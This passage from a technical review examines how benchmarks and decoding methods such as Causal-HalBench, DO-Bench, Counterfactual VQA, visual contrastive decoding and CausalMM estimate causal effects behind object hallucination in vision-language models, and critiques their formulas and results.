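In the two-step prompt, X is the input, S is the description of the foreground and A is the final answer. The first requirement fails because the model still sees the image in the second step, so the image can affect the answer without going through the description. Hiding the image would fix this, but then the model couldn't describe the background.

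The calculation fails as well. The inner sum averages over other inputs x', in proportion to how common they are. Huang and colleagues replace this average with the current input x, which leaves

sum over s of P(s | x) × P(A | s, x) = P(A | x)

This is the probability of the answer after running the two steps, with no adjustment. Measuring the effect of the prompt requires none, because the experimenter chooses the prompt and no hidden variable influences that choice. The fall in CHAIR from 9.0% to 5.6% is therefore a total effect of changing the prompting procedure. This reduction may be useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the procedure blocked a context factor. For the boy in the field, the description of the foreground already mentioned a frisbee, and so did the final caption.

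### Replacing a skier with a bear

Later benchmarks control more carefully what changes and what stays the same. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace one object in a photograph and then ask about the new object and others. In their example, a bear replaces a person on skis. The questions are about the skis, which appear in both versions, a snowboard, which appears in neither, and the bear, which appears only in the edited version.

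To make the edits, Xu and colleagues took an annotated object (here the person) and sampled a companion (the skis), favouring objects that often appear with the first in MS COCO. They then listed the objects that appear least often with the companion and had Gemini, Google's VLM, choose a suitable replacement from the list. A segmentation model outlined the person, and an inpainting model filled a slightly enlarged outline with a bear. After discarding poor images by hand, they had 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 questions.

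The snowboard questions come closest to testing object hallucination because they ask about absent objects that often appear with the replaced one. If the person's presence encourages false "yes" answers, the swap should lower their rate. The table gives these rates, calculated from the published accuracies, and the results for the other questions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

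| Model | False "yes" about absent objects, original → edited | Fall in accuracy on unchanged objects | New objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9 → 17.8 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2 → 5.0 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8 → 14.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9 → 19.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6 → 20.5 | 2.8 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3 → 6.0 | 3.8 | 14.4 |
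| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 → 1.9 | 1.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.0 → 7.5 | 3.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6 → 12.3 | 8.1 | 21.4 |

The swap removed about two fifths of Kimi-VL's false "yes" answers and about a quarter of InternVL2.5's. For four of the nine models, the change was half a point or less, which could easily be chance with 2,774 such questions on each side. The replaced object therefore matters a lot to some models, but most of the false "yes" answers remained after the swap in all nine.

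The swap also changes two things at once, removing a person and adding a bear. A model might stop reporting a snowboard because the person is gone or because the bear makes the scene unusual. Comparing the bear with a replacement that often appears with skis would help separate these explanations.

Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, citing Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT as examples. Their evidence for this is weak. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on unchanged objects falls the least, and its false "yes" rate barely changes. It does badly only on the new objects, missing 27.3% of them, but this measure has no before-and-after comparison. The model also missed 30.0% of the companion objects in the original, unedited photographs. A general tendency to answer "no" would explain both figures.

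### Keeping the picture and changing the text

DO-Bench, the benchmark of 124 generated scenes by Wang and colleagues, varies the text and the view of the scene separately. Each scene contains an object that is unusual there and lacks a typical one, which the researchers have edited out. With the full picture, they ask about each object four times, once with a neutral question and three times after statements of increasing certainty. For the present object, these statements falsely claim that it is not there, beginning with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". The researchers also ask the neutral question about the present object in two cropped views, one showing the object with its neighbours and the other the object alone. This gives ten runs per scene and 1,240 in all.

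Wang and colleagues call the strength of the statement the "contextual prior", but the statement is a claim in the prompt, unlike the expectation that a kitchen scene creates. The experiment measures how far a model's answers follow that claim. The main text gives the wording only for objects that are present. For an absent object, a statement that it is missing would be true and should help the model, so the statement would have to say the object is present to conflict with the image.

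They tested 14 open models and three closed ones, and summarised the results in two scores. PriorRobust is 100 minus the average error rate across the four strengths of statement, with the first and last given half weight. PerceptionAbility is the percentage of correct answers on the two cropped views.

| Model | PriorRobust | PerceptionAbility |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.4 | 89.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.8 | 67.9 |
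| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.7 | 85.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 63.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.6 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.5 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.5 | 92.7 |

Neither PriorRobust nor PerceptionAbility is a total effect. PriorRobust would be 50 both for a model that was wrong half the time whatever the user claimed and for one whose error rate rose steadily from 0% to 100% as the claims grew more certain. The total effect of the most certain claim is the error rate under that claim minus the error rate under the neutral question. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100 on PerceptionAbility, because every cropped view contains the object.

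The error curves are more informative because the picture stays the same along each one. Many of the open models denied present objects more often as the user's claim became more certain, and the closed models' curves were generally flatter. In a test on four InternVL2.5 models, Wang and colleagues combined all four claim strengths with all three views. Stronger claims increased the misses in every view, and closer views reduced them at every strength. This is good evidence that the wording and the visibility of the object both affect false denials. These results don't show how much the scene contributes to a false "yes", because no run tested the same absent object in a scene where it would be unexpected.

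In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erase one member of a familiar pair from photographs, such as the wheels beneath a skateboard. This part of the benchmark has 1,595 edited photographs and 19,140 questions. Accuracy with standard prompts ranged from 29.3% for LLaVA-1.6-7B to 64.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. These scores are for edited photographs, so they don't isolate an effect of the visible skateboard.

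Average accuracy was 57.8% for direct questions and 69.3% for questions that first reminded the model what is normally there, although Zhou and colleagues had designed the reminders to mislead. Accuracy fell to 31.6% when the model was asked to choose between the erased object and something absurd, such as wheels or chicken wings. Both options are wrong, so these errors may partly come from the model not rejecting the choice.

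### Edits that change too much

All of these designs depend on the quality of the edit. Huang and colleagues suggest that removing a large object can leave a patch of background that produces new hallucinations. The edit can also leave traces of the erased object. In the skateboard example from ReactBench, "a slight shadow" is an accepted answer to a question about what is beneath the board. A model that reports wheels may be relying on what skateboards usually look like, or it may be reacting to the shadow.

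A larger mask removes more of these traces but risks damaging neighbouring objects. In Causal-HalBench, a mask that covers the skier could also clip the skis. The skis would then be harder to recognise, and accuracy would fall even if the model had learned no association between skis and people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting can disrupt neighbouring objects. They checked the edited regions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The score for the original object fell from 26.5 to 22.4 and the score for the new one rose from 20.6 to 27.5, which suggests that the bears are recognisable. But the skis may lie partly or wholly outside the checked regions.

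Wang and colleagues tested whether visible traces of editing explained the false "yes" answers in DO-Bench. They scored each edit for changes at its boundary, inconsistent lighting and other flaws, then correlated the score with the number of false "yes" answers in ten open models. The correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.04, and none was statistically significant. With 124 scenes, a strong relationship is unlikely, but a weak one could go undetected. As they point out, the test also doesn't rule out that the errors came from edits that look clean but make no sense in the scene. A smaller check with 50 edited real photographs produced the same general trends.

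One way to reject careless edits is to measure where the pixels changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a detector and a segmentation model to outline the target object, then requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. This rejects an edit that replaces a kettle but also alters the rest of the kitchen. However, an object's shadows and reflections often fall outside the outline, so a strict limit could favour edits that leave them unchanged when the object itself has changed.

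A generator processes the whole image when it edits a photograph, so the edited version may also differ from the original in fine texture throughout. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) addresses this by having Gemini reproduce the unedited images with the same objects, background, lighting and camera angle, so that the edited and unedited images come from the same image model.

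Suppose a VLM falsely reports a cup in 20% of original kitchen photographs, 26% of regenerated ones, and 16% of those regenerated without the coffee machine. Comparing the photographs without the machine to the originals suggests that removing it lowers the error rate by 4 percentage points. Comparing them to the regenerated photographs with the machine gives 10 points, because this excludes the 6 points that regeneration added. A sham edit can serve a similar purpose. The researcher erases an irrelevant object of the same size, such as a wall clock, and subtracts the effect of that edit from the effect of erasing the machine.

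### Confounding in the training data

Even a perfect edit would not show where the model learned to associate kitchens with cups. In the causal graph of Causal-HalBench, "co-occurrence bias" from the training data influences both the image and the answer, so Xu and colleagues call it a confounder. They describe replacing the skier as an intervention that breaks the link between this bias and the image.

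This mixes up two stages. When someone tests a trained model, its weights are fixed, and they are the same for the skier and the bear. A confounder makes two variables vary together, which a constant cannot do. The learned association is part of the mechanism that turns an image into an answer. The researcher chooses the image, and nothing in the model influences that choice. For any complete image x and a fixed question, then,

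P(answer | image = x) = P(answer | do(image = x))

The model responds the same way to the same pixels whether they come from a camera or an image editor, so removing the "do" from Xu and colleagues' formula would not change the result. The average effect they compute is still a valid comparison between two sets of images.

When the treatment is one feature of the image, such as a coffee machine, comparing ordinary kitchen photographs with and without it can be confounded by other differences between the photographs. Comparing a photograph with a copy in which the feature has been edited out avoids this problem. Neither comparison varies the training data. To test whether co-occurrence in training caused the error, one could train two otherwise identical models, one on data in which cups are no more common in kitchens than elsewhere, and show both the same photograph.

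In *Causal-LLaVA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) intervene in training by changing the architecture instead of the data. They first compared the average internal vectors for different objects in LLaVA. In the output of the image encoder, which stayed frozen in training, the vector for dining tables was not especially close to those of the ten objects that most often appear with tables, but in the output of the trained projector, these vectors formed a tight cluster. This suggests an effect of training, but objects that often appear together are often related in meaning too, so the clustering could reflect co-occurrence or meaning.

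To separate the objects, Hu and colleagues propose back-door adjustment, which averages over the values z of a confounder:

P(Y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(Y | x, z) × P(z)

Without the adjustment, the weights would be P(z | x). For a picture of a table, chairs would get more weight than toasters, because chairs appear with tables more often. With P(z), an object's weight doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

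Calculating this sum during training takes a lot of computation, so they approximate it. They build a dictionary with an average vector for each object category and feed the network a weighted average of these vectors, instead of averaging the network's output over them. But a trainable attention layer sets the weights from the current image, so a picture of a table can still give chairs more weight than toasters. The adjustment is supposed to remove this dependence, so the attention layer does not implement the formula, though it may be useful.

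The gains were small. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRi fell from 14.9% to 14.8%, and the adversarial POPE score rose from 84.21 to 84.55. In all three models that Hu and colleagues retrained, scores improved less in the adversarial setting than in the other two POPE settings. Removing co-occurrence bias should help most in the adversarial setting, because its questions ask about objects that often occur with those in the picture. For the two older LLaVA models, they also doubled the batch size and halved the learning rate in the first stage of training, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the new layers.

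## The language prior as a direct effect that bypasses the image

A model that says "yes" to "Is there a cup?" whatever the photograph shows would give the same answer before and after every image edit. Its error would come from the language prior, the tendency to give an answer that is likely from the text alone. Many methods for reducing hallucination rest on a causal argument about this prior:

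1. A question can affect the answer without the image.
2. This influence is a direct effect of the question, because it bypasses the processing that combines question and image.
3. Running the model without the image measures it.
4. Subtracting it leaves an answer grounded in the image.

The evidence for the first claim is good. The other three depend heavily on how the network is built and on what replaces the image.

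### Answers without an image

In early visual question answering (VQA) datasets, models could guess many answers correctly from the question alone. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang et al., 2020) notes that on the first VQA dataset, always answering "tennis" to questions about sports gives about 40% accuracy, and always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" gives about 90%.

Recent models also answer questions about images they never received. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a test in which several models had to choose which of four things was visible, with no image attached. GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. The test had only two questions, and the instruction to answer with a single phrase discouraged the models from pointing out that the image was missing. In a larger test in *Teaching Vision-Language Models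 to Decline* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 73% of questions when the image was completely black.

It doesn't follow that the same process causes errors when there is a real image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes that idea as a hypothesis and reports no known test of it on a model's internal representations. In a suggestive example from *NoLan* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-13B answers "seven" when given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and also when the picture is removed. But the model could also have answered "seven" to the picture because it miscounted the dwarfs.

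Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, looked for a more general pattern. Their models filled in a missing word in a sentence about a photograph, such as what some women are playing on a beach. The researchers measured the prior by running the same model on the sentence alone:

prior score = P(text-only answer) ÷ [P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer)]

Across 2,839 items, a higher prior score was associated with more errors in all five models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters. Rarity could confound this association, because an unusual activity is less likely given the text and may well be harder to recognise in the picture.

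Removing part of the image is closer to an intervention. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) deleted random visual tokens and found that accuracy on POPE fell by about 3% at a setting of 0.75. The paper's formula defines this setting as the share of tokens kept, but its discussion treats it as the share deleted. Even if only a quarter of the tokens remained, they may have been enough to recognise most objects, so the small drop doesn't show that the models were answering from the text.

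### Three branches and a constant

Counterfactual VQA turned the argument into a method. Niu and colleagues worked with models that predate today's VLMs and choose an answer from a fixed list. Their causal graph has four paths:

```
question -------------------------> answer
question --> fused knowledge -----> answer
image -----> fused knowledge -----> answer
image ----------------------------> answer
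```

They built a network to match. One branch receives only the question and gives each candidate answer a score z_q. Another receives only the image and gives a score z_v. The third is an ordinary VQA model, which receives both and gives a score z_k. A fusion function h combines the three scores. In the simpler of their two versions, called SUM,

h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The other version, Harmonic, first converts each score with σ and then multiplies the results. Training rewards correct answers from the fused score and also from the question-only and image-only branches, so the question branch learns to guess as well as it can without the image.

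The network has no way to process a missing input, so a learned constant c replaces the output of any branch that lacks one. The constant is the same for every answer, which amounts to a uniform guess. With both inputs replaced, the score is h(c, c, c), and the effects are

total effect = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(c, c, c)

natural direct effect of the question = h(z_q, c, c) − h(c, c, c)

total indirect effect = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

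To compute the direct effect, the method sets the image and the fused knowledge to their "no input" values. The third line is the first minus the second, and the method picks the answer with the largest difference. Niu and colleagues set c by minimising the mismatch between the answer probabilities with and without the image. Otherwise, one of the two terms could dominate the subtraction merely because its scores were more spread out.

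The subtraction leaves the image's own direct path in the result, along with the path through fused knowledge. Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, argue that the method therefore sometimes names a prominent object when the question calls for a number or a "yes" or "no". They instead subtract h(z_q, z_v, c), which replaces only the fused knowledge, so the subtraction removes both direct paths.

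### Harmful bias and useful context

Niu and colleagues want to remove the harmful bias a model gets from the question, such as assuming that bananas are yellow, but keep the useful context, such as knowing that "What colour" calls for a colour. An earlier method, RUBi, trains with a question-only branch and discards it at test time. Niu and colleagues argue that this loses the context, and that the total indirect effect preserves it because the question is present in both terms.

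The formula does not support this very well. Here are invented scores for a photograph of green bananas and the question "What colour are the bananas?", using SUM with c = 0:

| Answer | Question branch (z_q) | Other two branches (z_v + z_k) | Sum of all three | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| green | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| wooden | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.43 |

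The ordinary score is highest for "yellow". The total indirect effect correctly ranks "green" above "yellow", but it ranks "wooden" above both, even though the question branch gave "wooden" a very low score. When the evidence from the other two branches is above the "no input" level, a higher question score always lowers the total indirect effect, and this also holds for the Harmonic version. The useful context therefore has to come from the fused branch, which also receives the question and can give "wooden" a very low score.

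RUBi combines its scores differently, as z_k × σ(z_q). Its total indirect effect is (z_k − c) × σ(z_q), which does favour answers that suit the question when z_k is above c. Choosing answers by this effect raised RUBi's accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69% on VQA-CP v2, where the usual answers to each question type differ between training and test.

### Where the gains came from

The main results use UpDn, an attention-based VQA model, as the third branch. VQA v2 is an ordinary benchmark, in which the training and test answers are similarly distributed. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

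| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 39.74 | 63.48 |
| Counterfactual VQA, Harmonic | 49.74 | 63.73 |
| Counterfactual VQA, SUM | 53.55 | 63.54 |

Most of the gain on VQA-CP v2 came from training with the extra branches. When Niu and colleagues trained all three branches but answered with the ordinary VQA branch alone, accuracy was already 47.97% for Harmonic and 47.29% for SUM. The subtraction added 1.8 points for Harmonic and 6.3 for SUM. With SUM, it raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 72.3% to 91.2%, but raised accuracy on "number" and "other" questions by about a point or less.

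VQA-CP v2 also favours this kind of method. If the common answers differ between training and test, lowering the scores of the common training answers raises accuracy even if the model uses the image no better than before. The steady score on VQA v2 shows that the correction does little harm there, but it isn't evidence of better grounding.

The results also depend on the constant c. With another base model, S-MRL, the SUM version scored 55.05% when c was the same for every answer, 38.06% when the constants followed the answer frequencies in the training data, and 27.52% when each answer had its own freely learned constant. S-MRL alone scored 38.46%. Niu and colleagues prefer the uniform constant partly because a person with no information would guess at random. However, someone who knew only what people usually ask might well guess according to the training frequencies, and setting the constants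 that way removed the whole gain.

Vosoughi and colleagues reached 59.06% accuracy on VQA-CP v2 with UpDn, and 52.9% on number questions, compared with 13.0% for SUM. They also introduced a new fusion function, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subtracting both direct paths.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Modern VLMs have no question-only branch to subtract. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the whole model twice instead, once on the image v and once on a copy v′ with random noise added. For each possible next word y, with the question x unchanged, they compute

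new score = (1 + α) × logit(y | v, x) − α × logit(y | v′, x)

The same formula can be written as

new score = logit(y | v, x) + α × [logit(y | v, x) − logit(y | v′, x)]

The part in square brackets corresponds to the total indirect effect in Counterfactual VQA. In that paper, the fused branch returns c whenever the image is missing, so h(z_q, c, c) is the network's score for the question without an image. The "total indirect effect" is therefore the total effect of supplying the image while the question stays the same. The part in square brackets is also this effect, but measured against a noisy image instead of a missing one.

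The match is not complete, because visual contrastive decoding keeps the ordinary score and adds the effect to it. Suppose the "yes" minus "no" logit difference for the cup is +1.0 on the kitchen photograph and +1.5 on the noisy copy. The effect of the clear image is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so choosing by the effect alone gives "no". With α = 1, the value Leng and colleagues use, the new logit difference is 2 × 1.0 − 1.5 = +0.5, so the answer stays "yes". It would change to "no" only if the difference on the noisy copy were above +2.0.

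Leng and colleagues also limit the correction by discarding any word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the most likely word's, to stop the subtraction from promoting nonsense. The method therefore can't correct confident hallucinations. For example, if "yes" leads "no" by more than about 2.3 logits on the original image, "no" is discarded however strongly the noisy copy favours "yes".

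A noisy image can still influence the model's answer. In one of their examples, a black banana lies among other fruit, and as the noise increases, "black" becomes less likely and the model prefers "yellow" and "green", which looks like the effect of a language prior. But they also found that when the picture contained a dining table, noise increased hallucinations of objects that often appear with one, so the noisy image must still show something of the table. A noisy kitchen may likewise still be recognisable as a kitchen after the kettle has become a blur, and subtracting the score from the noisy image would then remove some of the influence of the scene along with that of the question.

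Subtracting the model's output for a blank image would remove the language prior but leave the influence of the scene. If a kitchen in the image makes the model report a cup that isn't there, the false "yes" is an effect of the image, so it remains after the subtraction. This is a serious problem for the claim that subtraction leaves grounded reasoning, because it leaves everything the image contributes, including misleading associations.

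Leng and colleagues report that contrastive decoding raises F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 7.4 points on POPE. However, *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that the method reduces object hallucination at all.

### Treble Counterfactual VLMs

*Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) carries the formulas of Counterfactual VQA over to VLMs almost unchanged. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, go further and try to correct the direct effects of the image, the text and the combination of the two. They suspect that hallucinations occur when one of the inputs affects the answer without passing through the fusion F of text t and image v. They define the direct effect of the image as

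Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v\*, F(t, v\*))

where v\* is an altered image. But the fusion also changes here, from F(t, v) to F(t, v\*), so this is the total effect of altering the image. For a natural direct effect with v\* as the baseline, the first term would have to be Y(t, v, F(t, v\*)), with the fusion held at its value for the altered image. Their formula for the text has the same problem.

In practice, they don't compute these differences in the output. They compare internal representations in three ways, using 50 randomly chosen examples from MS COCO:

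| Intended effect | What they change | Difference they record |
|---|---|---|
| Image | random masks cover parts of each photograph | original minus average masked image |
| Text | a GPT model writes a hallucinated version of each caption | original minus hallucinated caption, at the last token |
| Combination | a black image replaces the photograph, or there is no image | black image minus no image |

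For each row, principal component analysis reduces the 50 differences to the direction along which they vary most. At test time, the method adds the image direction to the visual representations and the other two to the text representations, at every layer and position, each with a weight of 0.9.

So the method shifts the model's representations rather than subtracting a direct effect from the answer. If the image direction keeps the sign in the table, adding it moves the representation away from that of a masked image, which should strengthen the image's influence. This might well help, but it is the opposite of removing a direct effect of vision. The first version of the paper defined the image and text differences with the opposite signs, as masked minus original and hallucinated minus original, but added them in the same way and reported the same POPE scores for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.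 The sign of a principal direction is arbitrary, so the formulas alone do not determine what the method does to the model.

The gains on POPE were largest for the older models. The table shows the adversarial setting, with error rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects missed | False "yes" about absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
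| LLaVA-1.5 | 76.0 → 81.7 | 23.2 → 12.7 | 24.7 → 23.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 72.4 → 76.2 | 16.9 → 10.1 | 38.3 → 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4 → 83.8 | 31.0 → 28.4 | 2.2 → 4.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from recognising more of the objects that were present. The false "yes" rate hardly changed for the two older models and rose for Qwen2.5-VL. If the method had removed a language prior that favoured plausible objects, that rate should have improved most.

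The results are better on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 96 questions of several kinds. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 64.6% to 45.8%, and its average score rose from 2.06 to 2.82, compared with 2.69 for visual contrastive decoding. Using 25, 75 or 100 examples instead of 50 gave average scores of 2.45, 2.62 and 2.58. The 2.82 is probably somewhat inflated, because 50 was the best setting on the benchmark itself.

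### No separate path for language

In Counterfactual VQA, Niu and colleagues built the direct path from question to answer into the model as a separate branch, so its score z_q does not depend on the image. Most current VLMs process the image and question through the same layers, so no part of the network computes a question-only score when an image is present.

Researchers can still replace the image with a blank one and ask the question. This measures how the question affects the answer when the image is blank, but that need not match its effect when the image is real. Here is an invented example with two questions and two images, again using "yes" minus "no":

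| Image | "Is there a cup?" | "Is there a giraffe?" | Effect of asking about a cup instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Kitchen without a cup | +1.0 | −5.0 | 6.0 |

Changing the question raises the score by 2.0 when the image is blank and by 6.0 when it shows the kitchen. The extra 4.0 is an interaction between the question and the image, so calling the 2.0 the "direct effect of language" and the rest "visual" is a choice to count the interaction as visual.

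The word "direct" is also misleading. The question doesn't change the image, so the image is a second input and not a mediator. The effect of the question with a blank image is therefore a total effect under one condition. To define a direct effect in a VLM, a researcher has to name an internal mediator, such as the attention from the question to the image, and hold it at a stated value.

### What to use as "no image"

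A blank image is also an unusual input, and the language model can respond to its blankness. When asked "Is there a cup?" about a grey rectangle, a model may correctly answer "no" because it detects that the image is empty, while still leaning towards "yes" for any photograph of a room. The blank image would then make the language prior look weaker than it is.

Leaving the image out avoids this but changes the input in other ways, since the model receives fewer tokens and the question occupies different positions. It is also not possible in every experiment. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work compared the full input with the text alone, but it used a blank image because the hallucination detectors needed some image representation. *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* treats the difference between a black image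 and no image as an effect worth measuring, which suggests that the two are not interchangeable.

The colour of the blank image seems to matter less. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72.6% of questions with a black image, 73.2% with white, 73.6% with noise and 74.6% with grey, compared with 79.2% with a wrong photograph of a similar kind. These figures don't show whether the model gave the same answers each time.

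Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, found correlations above 0.90 between the scores from grey, black, white and noise images. This suggests that these baselines rank questions similarly. But if one baseline gave every question a score two points higher than another did, the correlation would stay the same while the result of subtracting the baseline would shift by two points. With yes/no questions, a shift of this size could change many answers.

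One alternative is to average the scores over many unrelated photographs that do not contain the object. The average would reflect what the model tends to output for ordinary pictures, which is closer to what people usually mean by a prior. The scenes in those photographs would also affect the average, so it would not measure language alone either.

### Colours and materials on a grey background

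Zhang and colleagues used a uniform grey image to test whether the language prior explains attribute errors. They asked three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters questions such as whether a jacket is leather, once with the real photograph and once with the grey image. The correct answer was "no" for 3,597 of the questions. Each time, they recorded the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

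They report that the real-image score predicts false "yes" answers far better than the grey-image score, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 against 0.07 to 0.18. The real-image correlations are high almost by definition, because the model answers "yes" exactly when that score is positive. The score is therefore the decision itself and cannot be evidence about its cause. Another of their tests is circular in the same way. They select 278 cases in which the grey image favours "yes" and the real image favours "no", and observe that none is a hallucination, but the model answers "no" in all of these cases and so cannot give a false "yes".

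The weak correlation for the grey image is less informative than it seems. A prior that added two points to every question's score would cause many false "yes" answers without correlating with them, because a correlation only reflects differences between questions. The grey-image score is also the same for every photograph paired with a given question, so it cannot explain why the model errs on one photograph and not another.

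Comparing words avoids this second problem. Among 49 colour words, those with a higher average grey-image score also had more false "yes" answers (rank correlation 0.42). For about 45 material words, the correlation was 0.03. This suggests that the language prior matters for colours but not for materials, though the estimates are rough with so few words. The approximate 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.16 to 0.63 for colours and from −0.26 to 0.32 for materials.

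Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the decision. They subtracted a multiple of the grey-image score from the real-image score and answered "yes" only if the result was positive. The table shows the false "yes" rates in per cent:

| Model | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 → 22.2 | 15.7 → 15.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 → 15.4 | 19.5 → 19.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 → 29.8 | 25.8 → 18.6 |

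They interpret the colour result as a misplaced threshold rather than a dominant prior. But they subtract their own estimate of the prior, so the result is at least as consistent with a dominant prior. The correction may also merely make the models answer "yes" less often. For InternVL3.5-4B, the share of "yes" answers fell from 54.4% to 37.8%, while accuracy rose by only 1.7 points. Subtracting the same constant from every score would show whether the grey image contributes anything beyond a stricter threshold.

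The comparison with visual contrastive decoding is hard to use because the paper reports two sets of colour results for that method. In one, the false "yes" rates are the same as without it, and in the other they are about 4 points higher.

The evidence on materials is clearer. For words such as "rubber", "paper" and "leather", the average grey-image score was zero or negative, so the text and the grey image together did not favour "yes". With real photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B still wrongly said "yes" 44% of the time for rubber, 42% for paper and 26% for leather. The photographs raised the score for the wrong answer relative to the grey image, so these errors are effects of the image. Subtracting a negative prior would make the false "yes" stronger.

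## Attention and already written text as mediators

Researchers looking for a mediator inside a VLM often choose attention. The text a model has already written can also be a mediator, because once a caption mentions a cup, that mention is part of the input for every later word.

### Overwriting attention

An attention head computes its weights with a function called softmax, which makes them all positive and makes them add up to one. The head's output is

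output = sum over positions j of weight(j) × value(j)

where value(j) is a vector that the head computes from the hidden state at position j.

The attention weights depend on the image, the question and any earlier words, so the kitchen can influence the answer by changing them. This makes the weights a mediator, but only for part of what the head does. They determine how much each position's value vector contributes to the head's output, but not what that vector contains. If a researcher runs the kitchen photograph with the weights fixed at those from the plain picture, the value vectors still come from the kitchen photograph, so the direct effect includes any influence that reaches the answer through those vectors.

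Changing one weight also changes the others, because they have to add up to one. Here is an invented head that gives most of its weight to the system prompt, the fixed instructions that come before the image:

| Intervention | System prompt | Image | Question and earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Double the image's weight, scale down the rest | 0.525 | 0.40 | 0.075 |
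| Share out the system prompt's weight in proportion | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Delete the system prompt's weight | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the head attends more to the image but also less to the question, and either change could alter the answer. In the last row, the weights on the image and the question are unchanged, but the head's weights add up to 0.30, which never happens in an ordinary run.

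### CausalMM: replacing whole attention maps

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, replace a model's attention with artificial patterns and subtract the result. They call the method CausalMM. Its causal graph has two attention mediators, one in the image encoder and one in the language model:

```
image ---------> encoder attention --------> visual tokens --> answer
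question ------> language-model attention -------------------> answer
```

The image also affects the visual tokens directly, and the question affects the answer directly. Two more variables, the visual prior and the language prior, represent biases in the parameters of the encoder and the language model. Each prior affects the attention in its own part of the network and also affects the answer through other paths. The graph has no arrow from the visual tokens to the language model's attention, although that attention depends on them in any VLM that places them in the token sequence.

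They tried four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | How they make it | Where they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | draw each weight at random and rescale it | encoder and language model |
| Uniform | give every position the average weight | encoder and language model |
| Reversed | subtract each weight from the largest one | encoder and language model |
| Shuffled | move the weights to random places in the image | encoder only |

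Not all of these keep the sum of the attention weights at one. Reversing the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8. Unless the code rescales them afterwards, the reversed map changes the size of the head's output as well as how much each position contributes to it.

For either kind of attention, the effect they define is

effect = P(answer | normal attention) − P(answer | do(attention = replacement))

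with the same image and question in both terms. In the earlier notation this is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, m), where m is the replacement map. If m were the attention for the plain picture, M(0), the difference would be the total indirect effect of the kitchen through attention. A random map is not the attention for any picture, so the difference measures how much the answer depends on having a normal attention pattern at all. Scrambling the encoder's attention also damages the visual tokens, which makes it similar to adding noise to the image, as in visual contrastive decoding.

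To choose the next word, CausalMM adds both effects to the ordinary score:

new score = s + γ × [(s − s_v) + (s − s_t)]

Here s is the ordinary logit, s_v the logit with the encoder's attention replaced, s_t the logit with the language model's attention replaced, and γ the strength of the correction. Suppose the "yes" minus "no" logit difference for the cup is +1.0 normally, +1.4 with the first replacement and +1.8 with the second. With γ = 1, the corrected difference is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the answer changes to "no".

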